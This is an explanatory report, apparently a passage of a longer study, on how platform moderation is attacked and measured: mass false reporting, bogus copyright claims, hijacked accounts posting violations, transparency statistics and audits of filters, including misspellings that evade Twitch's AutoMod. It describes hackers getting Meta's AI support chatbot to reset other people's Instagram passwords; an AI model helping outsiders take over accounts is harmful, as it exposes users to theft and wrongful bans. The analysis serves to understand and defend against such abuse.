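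In 2023 the news organization ProPublica investigated a seller known as OBN, who wrote that he had made about $300,000 by getting Instagram accounts banned and restored. More than half a dozen people, with over 45 million followers between them, said they lost accounts shortly after he threatened them. One victim's lawsuit includes screenshots in which OBN says somebody paid him $3,000 to ban her. She paid him the same amount to reverse the ban, but her account stayed down.

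OBN had good reason to exaggerate his abilities, and Meta told ProPublica that he was usually lying to his customers about them. But Meta also acknowledged that he had briefly succeeded in getting accounts removed by abusing its enforcement systems. This admission makes OBN the best-documented seller of takedowns, although it does not establish how he got each account banned. He used false reports, duplicate accounts and hacked accounts. He also boasted of bribing Meta employees, but ProPublica could not identify any who had taken his money.

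Reporting an account can do damage even when its owner isn't accused of breaking a rule. In 2021 a former associate of OBN gained some fame for getting Instagram to treat the account of its head, Adam Mosseri, as a dead person's. Instagram reversed this after an hour.

### Claims from creators

Most people who have a post removed cannot find out how many users reported it or whether the reports were coordinated. For *The weaponization of platform governance*, Meisner (2023) interviewed social media creators about mass reporting and found that the attacks left them with few sources of support. Such interviews are good evidence of how a takedown affects a creator's work, but much weaker evidence of who or what caused it. They also cannot show how common the attacks are, because Meisner selected creators who had experienced them.

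*‘I need my girlfriend off TikTok’* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) reports that several Black creators suspected organized reporting campaigns, but they inferred this only from TikTok's removal of posts that did not seem to break any rule. Allen Polyakov, a gamer, had somewhat more evidence. TikTok had removed videos of him playing Fortnite for supposed nudity or sexual activity, and strangers had joined his live streams to boast that they were responsible. Their boasts suggest that somebody reported him, but a classifier can mistake a video game for nudity without any user reports. Polyakov won most of his appeals, but often only after two or three days, when the trend a video was following might have passed.

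The most recent allegations come from Ethiopia. In March 2026 Adonay Berhane, the country's most-followed TikTok creator with 5.4 million followers, said that a wave of removals had hit his account although he had only spoken calmly about life and healing. Sugebo (2026), in *When AI moderation becomes a weapon*, reports that other Ethiopian creators blame mass reporting for similar losses. Many also believe that people can buy takedowns, a claim that Sugebo says needs verification. Removals often coincided with rivalries between creators or with disputed content.

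Another plausible explanation, which Sugebo also discusses, is that filters have had little training data in Amharic, Tigrinya and Afaan Oromo, so they probably make more mistakes in these languages even when nobody is attacking. The two causes can combine, since a false report does more harm when the filter that checks it works poorly in that language.

TikTok (2026) replied that the article offered no concrete evidence of mass-reporting services, and said it had restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed worldwide between October and December 2025. That worldwide figure does not show what happened to a few Ethiopian accounts, and it includes only the mistakes that somebody discovered. Even 5% of about 175 million removals would be almost 9 million videos.

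### Does the number of reports matter?

Instagram tells users that the number of reports does not determine whether it removes something. This leaves open the possibility that each additional report makes removal more likely. TikTok (2021) went further and said that mass reporting does not increase the likelihood of removal by its safety team.

Suppose that each check of a valid post has a 1% chance of ending in a wrong removal. If the platform checks the post again after every report and the errors are independent, the chance that it removes the post within n checks is

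1 − 0.99ⁿ

False reports can get a valid post removed even if reviewers ignore how many there are, because each report can trigger another check. If each check independently has a 1% chance of wrongly removing the post, the chance of removal is about 10% after 10 checks and 63% after 100. The platform can prevent this increase by combining all reports about a post and checking it once.

An attacker can report many different posts by the same person. If the platform wrongly removes 1% of the valid posts it checks, and it checks 200 from one account once each, it will remove two on average, and there is an 87% chance that it removes at least one. Where repeated violations lead to a ban, the owner can lose the account after a few such mistakes, even if no post was reported more than once.

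In practice, moderation errors are not independent. A second check often reaches the same result as the first, and a borderline post is much more likely to be removed than a plainly harmless one. This may help explain ProPublica's finding that sellers of Instagram takedowns often choose people whose content verges on nudity.

The people who wrote mass-reporting tools for TikTok disagreed about what the tools could do. A 14-year-old from Denmark told the Los Angeles Times that his tool sped up the removal of videos that broke the rules and had no effect on others. A Saudi programmer thought the worst outcome for a valid account would be a short block on posting. A third programmer, from Kurdistan, said his tool had got valid videos removed until TikTok fixed the bug it relied on. Two academics the newspaper consulted thought such tools might have worked, but would need constant maintenance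 or a lot of manual effort.

The cases at Twitter and Meta show that organized false reports can do harm. At Twitter, the volume of reports seems to have contributed to the errors. Meta's admission about OBN shows that false reports worked on Instagram, but their number may not have mattered, since one convincing impersonation complaint may be enough. None of these cases proves many creators' belief that platforms automatically remove content after a fixed number of reports. TikTok's stronger claim remains untested, because that would require the company's own records of reports and decisions.

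### False copyright claims

A copyright complaint gives a platform a stronger reason to act than an ordinary report does. It is a formal statement from someone who claims to own, say, a photo in a post. A reviewer can confirm that the photo is there but usually cannot tell who owns it.

US law generally protects platforms from liability for their users' copyright violations if they promptly remove material after a proper notice and close the accounts of repeat offenders. A platform can therefore lose a lot of money by ignoring a valid claim, but rarely by accepting a false one. Several false claims can get the victim's entire account closed. The victim can file a counter-notice, but it must include a name and address, which the platform passes on to the person who complained. Anonymous critics of a government may be afraid to file one.

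Critics of Tanzania's government faced this kind of attack. On 2 December 2021 Twitter announced that it had suspended 268 pro-government accounts that had used copyright complaints against activists, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *The New Copyright Trolls*. Many of the accounts with African identities had previously posed as Russians, which suggests that somebody had outsourced part of the work. The digital rights group Access Now had already noticed the complaints in October 2020. The evidence of deliberate abuse is strong because Twitter itself identified the network and outsiders independently observed the same behavior.

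Disputes between individual creators are harder to judge. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) studies how YouTube creators publicly challenge copyright claims against their videos. A public challenge may pressure the claimant, but it does not prove fraud, because people can honestly disagree about who owns a clip or whether a creator may use it.

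### Rule-breaking posts from stolen accounts

Attackers who take over an account can get its owner punished by posting something that breaks the platform's rules. They do not need to deceive the filter, because it correctly detects the violation and the enforcement system penalizes the account that published it. The owner looks responsible unless the system also considers signs of a takeover, such as a new device or a recently changed email address.

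An appeal may not help if the reviewer only looks at the post again, because the post did break the rules. For the same reason, precision figures don't reflect the problem, since the removal counts as correct even if the platform also bans an innocent person.

JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States, probably suffered such an attack. Meta deleted its accounts over alleged child exploitation material, but hackers had seized them. Athenia Rodney, who has run the group for 17 years, said its content was family friendly. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to a US regulator and contacted Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until The New York Times intervened. The newspaper reported the case in July 2026, and *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes its findings.

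The takeover and the ban are well documented, but the link between them is less certain because Constantin does not describe what the hackers posted. They may have uploaded illegal images, or the filter may have misjudged something harmless. It is also unclear whether they wanted Meta to ban the group or had some other use for its accounts. In other cases, ProPublica's investigation of OBN found that he sometimes hacked accounts and posted offensive content to get them banned.

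In spring 2026, hackers got Meta's AI support chatbot to help them reset other people's Instagram passwords, which made many more accounts available for such attacks. The incident affected about 34,000 accounts, according to internal documents that Isaac and Tan reported on in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026). The hackers breached about 20,000 of these and took over more than 3,500 usernames. Isaac and Tan write that the flaw was discovered in May, but the attacks began around 17 April according to Meta's notice to the state of Maine, cited by Whittaker in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI* (2026).

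Meta blamed a failed identity check elsewhere in its system rather than the chatbot, and has fixed the flaw. Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were not vulnerable. Hackers posted political messages from the Obama White House's old account and a senior Space Force official's account. Neither Isaac and Tan nor Whittaker reports that Meta banned anyone over these posts, so the incident is evidence only of how easily outsiders could take over accounts.

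### Safeguards

One of Bursztein's two rules for dealing with feedback weaponization is never to tie penalties directly to feedback, so a platform has to combine reports with other evidence before it acts. For example, it could give a report more weight if 40 of the reporter's last 50 reports were correct than if only one was. It could also look for reports that arrive together from new or connected accounts. However, a shocking post can attract hundreds of honest reports within minutes, so a platform that ignored every sudden wave of reports would miss some of the worst violations.

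Bursztein's second rule is not to assume that the owner of content is to blame for abuse connected with it. For example, the owner of a photo with hundreds of fake likes may have bought them, but Google saw many cases in which attackers had artificially promoted other people's content to hide their own activity or get innocent users penalized. The same reasoning applies to stolen accounts. A platform can remove an illegal post and lock the account at once, but hold off on deleting the account until someone has checked who controlled it when the post appeared.

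Platforms already use some of these safeguards. Facebook told Kayser-Bril that it had invested significantly in technology to detect coordinated and automated reporting. According to Nimmo and colleagues, Meta's investigators remove networks by hand and then pass the patterns on to automated systems. In a July 2021 statement reported by the Los Angeles Times, TikTok said that people review reported posts. Human review helps only if the reviewers have enough time and knowledge, since they can also make mistakes, as Twitter's enforcement teams did in 2021.

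Account recovery is harder to secure because a thief may tell support the same story as the real owner. Meta told Isaac and Tan that automated support had helped 30% more users in the United States and Canada recover hacked accounts in 2025. The chatbot incident and the Iraqi teenager's account of his methods show the risk of making recovery too easy, but making it harder would leave more owners in Rodney's position.

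Article 23 of the EU's DSA requires platforms to warn anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices, and then to stop processing that person's notices for a reasonable period. This should stop a person who files hundreds of absurd complaints from one account, but it is much less useful against 200 people who each file one plausible complaint. The rule also concerns notices about illegal content, so it may not cover reports that a post breaks a platform's own rules.

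The DSA also requires platforms to tell users, where relevant, whether a notice led to a removal, so users no longer have to infer this from timing. They might still not learn whether the notice was part of a campaign. Platforms must not decide appeals solely by automated means.

If an appeal fails, users can turn to an independent dispute body. Under the 2020 proposal that Kayser-Bril discussed, they would have had to pay for this and would have got the money back only if they won. Now the platform bears the cost and the user pays at most a small fee, as Notebookcheck's article *Instagram* explains. The body's decision does not bind the platform, but the user can still go to court.

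## What platforms report about removals and accuracy

Each time a platform removes or restricts something a user posted, the DSA requires it to explain the decision in a "statement of reasons" and send a copy to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. Platforms must also publish totals in regular reports. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, most online services report once a year, and those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report every six months. The reports cover government orders, notices from users, removals, out-of-court disputes, the size and language skills of the moderation staff, and the accuracy and error rate of automated systems.

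The early reports were hard to compare because every company chose its own categories and file format. A common template took effect on 1 July 2025, and companies published the first reports using it in February 2026. The template uses the same categories as the database, so outsiders can now check the reports against the database, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

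### Figures for the second half of 2025

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) made this comparison for eight platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The table shows the results for six of them. The first two columns show how many actions, in millions, each platform took in the EU on its own initiative for violations of its own rules. These include removals and lesser restrictions, such as showing a post to fewer people. The last three columns show the companies' own figures for their automated systems.

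| Platform | Actions in report (millions) | Actions in database (millions) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 | 183.9 | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 55.9 | 53.1 | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 258.7 | 169.2 | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, users' content | 30.0 | 0.2 | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, ads | 48.3 | 49.0 | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |
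| X | 20.9 | none | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Snapchat | 19.8 | 0.7 | 84% | 94% | 95% |

The number of actions a platform reports should match the number it enters in the database. The two numbers roughly match for Facebook, for Instagram and for ads on YouTube. TikTok reported 90 million more actions than it entered. Snapchat reported almost 30 times as many as it entered, and YouTube reported about 180 times as many for users' content. X enters only decisions about illegal content, so none of its 20.9 million actions appear in the database.

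The share of automated decisions is just as uncertain. In the database, TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated, X marked almost none, and Facebook and Instagram marked none, although Meta describes extensive automation in its reports. According to X's entries, people made practically all of its decisions on the same day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. YouTube also reported far more automation than its database entries show. The database therefore seems to reflect how each company fills in the form at least as much as how it moderates.

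A statement of reasons does not identify the post it concerns, so outsiders cannot use the database to judge whether a decision was right. They have to rely on the companies' own accuracy figures.

### Newer figures from TikTok and Meta

TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026). TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. Part of the increase is due to TikTok including comments in the total since the second half of 2025, as Global Dating Insights reports. Over a slightly longer period, TikTok's EU moderation staff shrank from 6,354 people in October 2024 to 3,738.

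TikTok removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 and later restored 8.8 million, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Over 884,000 Kenyan TikTok videos removed in three months over violations* (2026). Automated systems made 178 million of the removals, or 97%, up from about 87% in the previous quarter. The increase could mean that TikTok automated much more of its moderation or that it changed how it counts removals.

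Meta estimates that its worldwide precision, the share of removals that were correct, averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026 (*Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026). By that estimate, about one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake.

### Why the accuracy rates are not comparable

The table lists an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52% for Facebook. Both figures can be right because violations are rare, as in the earlier example of a million posts.

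The other rows come from very different tests. If a company calculated its accuracy A, precision P and recall R from the same set of decisions, the share of violations in that set, v, follows from the definitions of the three measures:

v = (1 − A) / (1 − R + R(1 − P)/P)

For X, this is about 0.0116 / 0.0155, or 75% of the items on which X measured its filter that would have broken the rules. The same calculation gives 96% for TikTok and about 1% for user content on YouTube. It gives less than 1% for Facebook and less than 2% for Instagram, assuming that Meta rounded its figures to the nearest percent.

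Precision depends strongly on these shares. If only 1% of X's items had broken the rules, its filter would have had a precision of about 63% instead of 99.8%, with the same recall and false positive rate. X's figure therefore does not show that its filter is better than Facebook's.

For Snapchat, the formula gives a share above 100%, so its three figures cannot all describe the same set of decisions. They may be averages over different countries or types of content. Snap published a second version of its report, *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), on 1 April 2026, about a month after the first, so the figures may also have changed between versions.

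Recall is the hardest of the three to measure, because a company has to estimate how many violations it missed. The usual way is to have people check a random sample of the posts that stayed up. TikTok probably didn't calculate its 93.8% figure this way. According to Global Dating Insights, TikTok's systems also handled 93.8% of all violating content without human review in the same six months. If TikTok reported this share as its recall, the figure leaves out every violation that nobody found, so it shows how the company divided the work between software and staff, but not how much harmful content stayed up.

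YouTube's recall of 0.15%, by contrast, is implausibly low. If its 30 million actions on users' content had covered only 0.15% of violations, the EU would have had about 20 billion violations in half a year. YouTube more likely used an unusual definition of recall. Facebook's 52% looks poor next to most of these figures but is probably more informative, since the low share of violations suggests that Meta tested its filter on something close to ordinary traffic.

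Even figures from one company can differ. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives worldwide precision as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, while its EU report for the second half of 2025 gives 96% and 97%. The EU figures cover automated systems, while the worldwide ones also include decisions by human reviewers. The two reports may also differ in the rules, languages and types of content they cover.

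Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company obtains the worldwide figure. People review a sample of removed posts again and label each one as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third decides if they disagree. Meta concedes that these labelers also make mistakes and that the measurement covers only "the majority" of its enforcement actions. Outsiders cannot tell whether the excluded actions are more or less accurate.

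Meta also stated that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content that people produced in the third quarter of 2025. This figure is much lower than one removal in ten because it measures the same mistakes as a share of all content, not just removed content. People produced hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1% of every hundred billion is 100 million.

The EU template calls for accuracy figures in each of the 24 official languages, which could show which languages a filter handles badly. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and a national average can hide poor performance in a minority language. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of posts.

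### High proactive rates and missed violations

Platforms also report a proactive rate, the share of removed content that they found before any user reported it. TikTok's was 99.3% worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. Meta's rate for material that sexually exploits children was over 97% of 33.2 million items in the first half of 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026).

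The rate leaves out everything that the platform never removed. Suppose two platforms each have 10,000 violations, and every removal is correct.

| Platform | Found by the filter | Removed after user reports | Missed | Proactive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,970 | 30 | 7,000 | 99% | 30% |
| B | 8,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 94% | 85% |

Platform B removes nearly three times as many violations but has a lower proactive rate because it also acts on more user reports. Platform A could reach 100% by ignoring user reports. The rate can also be high because users seldom report some kinds of content, such as content that circulates only among people who want to see it.

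X published a figure with a similar flaw in 2024, when it stated that only 0.0123% of posts in the first half of that year had violated its rules. Digiday explains that X calculated this by dividing the number of posts it had removed or labeled by the total number of posts. A platform that stopped moderating would report a violation rate of zero by this method.

Meta and some other companies also estimate prevalence, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. This is a better guide to missed violations because it comes from a sample of what people saw, including content the filter didn't flag. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta estimated that violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21% of content views on Facebook.

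Prevalence still does not show how well a filter works, because it also depends on what people post. The figure for violent content had been 0.15% to 0.16% two quarters earlier, and Meta attributed the rise to world events. A filter with unchanged recall will let more violent videos through when a war produces more of them. Prevalence also gives little weight to harmful posts with small audiences, such as threats against one person.

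### Appeals and restored posts

TikTok rejected the allegations about mass reporting in Ethiopia, citing the small share of removed videos that it later restored as evidence of its accuracy. That share works out to 4.8% for the first quarter of 2026. But a platform can restore few videos because few people appeal.

The share of removals that a platform reverses on appeal depends on how many people appeal, even if the filter's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. If 5% of the people affected by a mistake appeal and 80% of them win, the platform restores 4,000 posts, or 0.4% of its removals. If half of them appeal and 80% of those win, it restores 40,000, or 4%.

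TikTok's 4.8% is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of its errors. If it restores only videos that it should not have removed, at most 95.2% of its worldwide removals were correct. That is lower than the 97.6% precision it reported for automated decisions in the EU, although the EU figure covers a different period and includes comments. Restored posts are also an imperfect count of mistakes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says the company also restores posts when circumstances change, and restores some without an appeal.

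People may choose not to appeal because, for example, a video no longer matters after a few days, they expect to lose, or the process puts them off. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's process for challenging moderation decisions does not comply with the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. If this is right, the design of Meta's process partly explains a low number of appeals there.

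Rejected appeals do not prove that the original decision was right. *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* describes how TikTok removed a video by the British fact-checking organization Full Fact, which says the video encouraged critical thinking about misinformation. TikTok's automated systems had flagged it for "violent and criminal behaviour", and TikTok rejected the appeal. The company lifted the penalty on the account only after Full Fact staff completed a quiz about its rules. A measure of errors based on successful appeals would count this removal as correct.

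The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms had reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions across the EU, or 30% of the 165 million that users had appealed through the platforms' own systems.

People who believe that a platform made a mistake are more likely to appeal than those who know they broke a rule, so appealed decisions probably contain an unusually high share of errors. The 30% is therefore not the error rate for all decisions. The 50 million, however, leaves out every mistake that nobody challenged. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied sent 630 million statements of reasons to the database in six months. At that pace, they alone would have sent about 2.5 billion in two years. This estimate is rough because the volume changes over time, but it suggests that users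 appealed well under a tenth of all decisions.

A few users go on to take their case to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Because these cases are so few and self-selected, they are an even weaker guide to the average decision.

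### Errors caused by attacks

None of these figures separates errors caused by attackers from ordinary errors. The EU template sorts decisions by the rule the content broke and by how the platform found it. The totals count a post removed because of false reports the same way as a post removed because a reviewer misunderstood it. A disguised post that stays up does not appear in the removal figures. It can affect estimates of recall or prevalence only if it is sampled and the labeler recognizes the disguised content.

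Rounding can also hide large attacks. Suppose a campaign of false reports got 100,000 valid Facebook posts removed in the EU in the second half of 2025. If the reported precision of 96% applied to all 171.8 million actions, Facebook would have made about 6.9 million mistakes without the campaign. The campaign would have lowered precision to 95.94%, which Facebook would still have reported as 96%.

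Ordinary faults can be just as hard to see. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that a software bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals in the fourth quarter of 2025, for what the company called a very brief period. Readers know about this increase, and that no attacker caused it, only because Meta mentioned it.

The best records for detecting reporting campaigns would be those of actions that followed a user's notice, but the two EU sources disagree even more on these. Snapchat entered about 1.76 million such actions in the database but only 2,961 in its report. X listed 388,095 in its report and none under that heading in the database. The median delay between a decision and its entry in the database was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X, and TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days of the half-year. A researcher who noticed a sudden wave of removals would often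 be looking at events several weeks old.

Platforms also have to report how many users they suspended for misusing the service. That count could include people who repeatedly filed baseless notices, but it would not show how many valid posts those people got removed.

### Meta's change of course in 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking program and change how it looks for violations. Its automated systems had searched for every kind of violation, but would now focus on illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, Meta would rely more on user reports. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the earlier approach had led to too many mistakes, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Kaplan also estimated that one or two of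 every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong.

This policy change deliberately accepted more missed violations in exchange for fewer wrong removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by half, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. Particle News' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* puts the worldwide decline in weekly mistakes at more than 90% by the third quarter. It also gives the only available totals, at least 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in that quarter. Particle News is a news aggregator, so its figures deserve some caution.

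The number of mistakes can fall without decisions becoming more accurate. If Kaplan's estimate was right, 100 removals in December 2024 included 10 to 20 mistakes. A 90% reduction in mistakes leaves one or two. By the third quarter of 2025, about one removal in ten was still wrong, so one or two mistakes correspond to 10 to 20 removals. On these figures, Meta avoided most of its former mistakes by removing 80% to 90% less content, and its precision improved only modestly. The estimates may not cover the same kinds of removal, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it.

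Removing fewer posts should lead to more missed violations, but Meta reported that prevalence stayed largely the same for most types of content. The posts that Meta stopped removing may have had few views, or many of them may not have broken any rule. When a platform relaxes a rule, some posts that used to be violations also stop counting toward prevalence, even if people see them just as often.

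When prevalence changed, the cause was often a change in how Meta measured it. In the third quarter of 2025, prevalence rose for nudity and violent content on both Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed the increases largely to better training and new procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. It gave the same explanation the following quarter, when the estimate for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. If such changes can raise an estimate by about half, small differences between quarters are weak evidence of a change in what users see.

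### Language models as reviewers

By 2025, Meta was using large language models to take posts out of the review queue when it was sure they broke no rules. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would shift much of the reviewing to more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. People would still make the most serious decisions. The new systems cover languages that 98% of people online speak, while the old ones covered about 80 languages.

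In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). For some types of content, the share could exceed 90% by the end of the year. ifeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) attributes the figure of one half to people familiar with the matter, not to Meta. Sources told the Financial Times that the change would save billions of dollars. Meta denies that cost is the reason and cites quality.

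Meta's main evidence is an internal test, in which it says its new systems on average "make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes this statement, which Meta gave to the Guardian in November. If the statement is right, the systems do better than people on both measures, which moving a threshold cannot achieve.

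Meta has given only relative figures. If human reviewers are wrong in 10% of their removals, 13% fewer mistakes would lower that to 8.7%. If they find 60 of every 100 violations, models that find 10% more would catch 66 and still miss 34. Meta has not published the starting values, the number of posts in the test or the margin of error. It is also unclear whether "mistakes" means only wrong removals or also includes missed violations.

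The outcome also depends on who decided the right answers. Meta says it compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using it. The "humans" who made more mistakes may therefore have been ordinary reviewers under time pressure. The result might have been different if those reviewers had been given more time or better instructions.

An average can hide large differences between languages. Suppose that human reviewers make 80 mistakes on English posts and 20 on posts in other languages. If a model makes 56 and 31 respectively, the total falls by 13%, from 100 to 87, even though mistakes in the other languages rise by more than half. Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems have particular trouble with nuance in languages other than English. The employees did not provide error rates, so their account and Meta's average could both be true.

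Results also vary with the type of violation. In one early test, Meta's systems caught twice as much content soliciting sex as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If the average gain across all violations is only 10%, the gain must be much smaller for other types, and for some the models may be worse than people. An average could also hide this unless Meta publishes separate results for each rule.

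It is also unclear which model the test covered. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta used Google's Gemini for moderation before telling staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The two may perform similarly, but a test of one does not establish the other's accuracy.

The most important unknown about attacks is what kind of posts the test contained. A test made up mainly of ordinary posts would show almost nothing about how the models handle disguised ones, such as the rewritten posts in the Alibaba experiment. The models also learn from human reviewers' past decisions, so they may repeat mistakes that false reports or disguised posts caused. A human reviewer provides some protection because people and software tend to make different mistakes. A language model reviewing posts flagged by another is more likely than a person to agree for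 the wrong reason.

It is unclear how often a person corrects such mistakes, even on appeals against disabled accounts, where Meta says that people have the final word. Constantin describes Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud, rejected her appeal after a week and told her that she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Meta's spokesman said that its older tools, not the new ones, had banned all five accounts that The New York Times had asked about, including Hanson's. If so, the language models did not cause these errors, but that does not explain why the appeals failed.

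Some sources complained to the Financial Times that Meta lacked adequate measures of how its new language models perform, which Meta disputes. Meta's published precision on Instagram rose from over 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 92% by mid-2026, but it hardly changed on Facebook. These figures are consistent with a modest improvement, though Meta has not shown that the language models caused it.

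Meta has also begun to use AI to help measure prevalence, and announced in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect this. The following report showed that the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credited to language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. The models may well have found more violations. But if similar models now help to label the samples, a disguised post that gets past the filter could also be mislabeled in the sample, and the estimate could fall even if users saw as much nudity as before. Meta could test for this by having people label part of each sample without seeing the model's label.

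## What outside checks find about wrong and missed removals

Outsiders cannot repeat Meta's internal test of its language models, but they can run messages whose correct label they know through a filter, or check which posts from a random sample are still online months later. Independent bodies also review decisions that users dispute, though these are not representative of all decisions.

### Twitch's live chat filter

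*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod, a filter that Twitch streamers can turn on to block suspicious messages in their live chat and show them to the stream's moderators. The researchers created streams that nobody else could see. One bot posted messages, a second recorded which ones appeared in the chat, and a third recorded which ones AutoMod had stopped. They used more than 107,000 messages from four research datasets that already labeled each one as hateful or harmless.

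At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages and wrongly blocked 16% of the harmless ones. The results varied widely between collections of messages.

| Collection | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC (real comments) | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate (written to fool classifiers) | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written, mostly implicit hate) | 7% | 2% |
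| Implicit Hate Corpus (real posts) | 6% | 3% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod was no more likely to stop a hateful message than a harmless one.

AutoMod relied heavily on slurs to detect hate. When the researchers took 110 hateful messages it had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs, it blocked all of them. They also tested whether it blocked acceptable messages. Twitch's rules allow sensitive words in an empowering context, so the researchers had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. It would block a much smaller share of ordinary harmless chat, because the test sentences all contained phrases likely to set off the filter, but the result shows that it largely ignored context.

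The audit also provides rare evidence of evasion against a platform's own filter. The researchers altered 50 sensitive phrases in six ways, such as adding spaces or changing the spelling. Some alterations reduced the share of phrases that AutoMod caught from 100% to 4%, although it still caught most altered versions of the most common slurs. The team had to create 30 developer accounts because Twitch kept banning its bots.

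In a comparison where AutoMod caught 24% of hateful messages, seven openly available language models given Twitch's guidelines as instructions each caught at least 72%. The larger models may be too slow for a chat filter, which has to decide almost instantly. The audit covered only English messages, and AutoMod may have changed since the tests ended in January 2025.

### The same text in different systems

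Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services and found similar weaknesses. Each cell in the table gives the share of valid texts a service wrongly flagged, then the share of hateful texts it missed. The hate in Civil Comments and HateXplain is mostly explicit, while much of the hate in SBIC and ToxiGen is implicit.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
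| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

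The 33.2% miss rate given for OpenAI on ToxiGen's hateful texts is probably a misprint. Its published accuracy there is 70.3%, and half of the texts were hateful, so it should have missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

Some errors come from the threshold rather than the model. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts, but it would score a random hateful text above a random harmless one about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. Other errors come from what the model learned. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although half of them were harmless.

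*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025), a University of Pennsylvania study, compared seven moderation systems. It combined the names of 125 groups with hostile, neutral or positive phrases to generate more than 1.3 million sentences, so that sentences about different groups were otherwise identical. The average score for hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for the French company Mistral's moderation service. The average ranged from 0.59 to 0.97 for hostile sentences about Christians and from 0.42 to 0.94 for those about "woke people".

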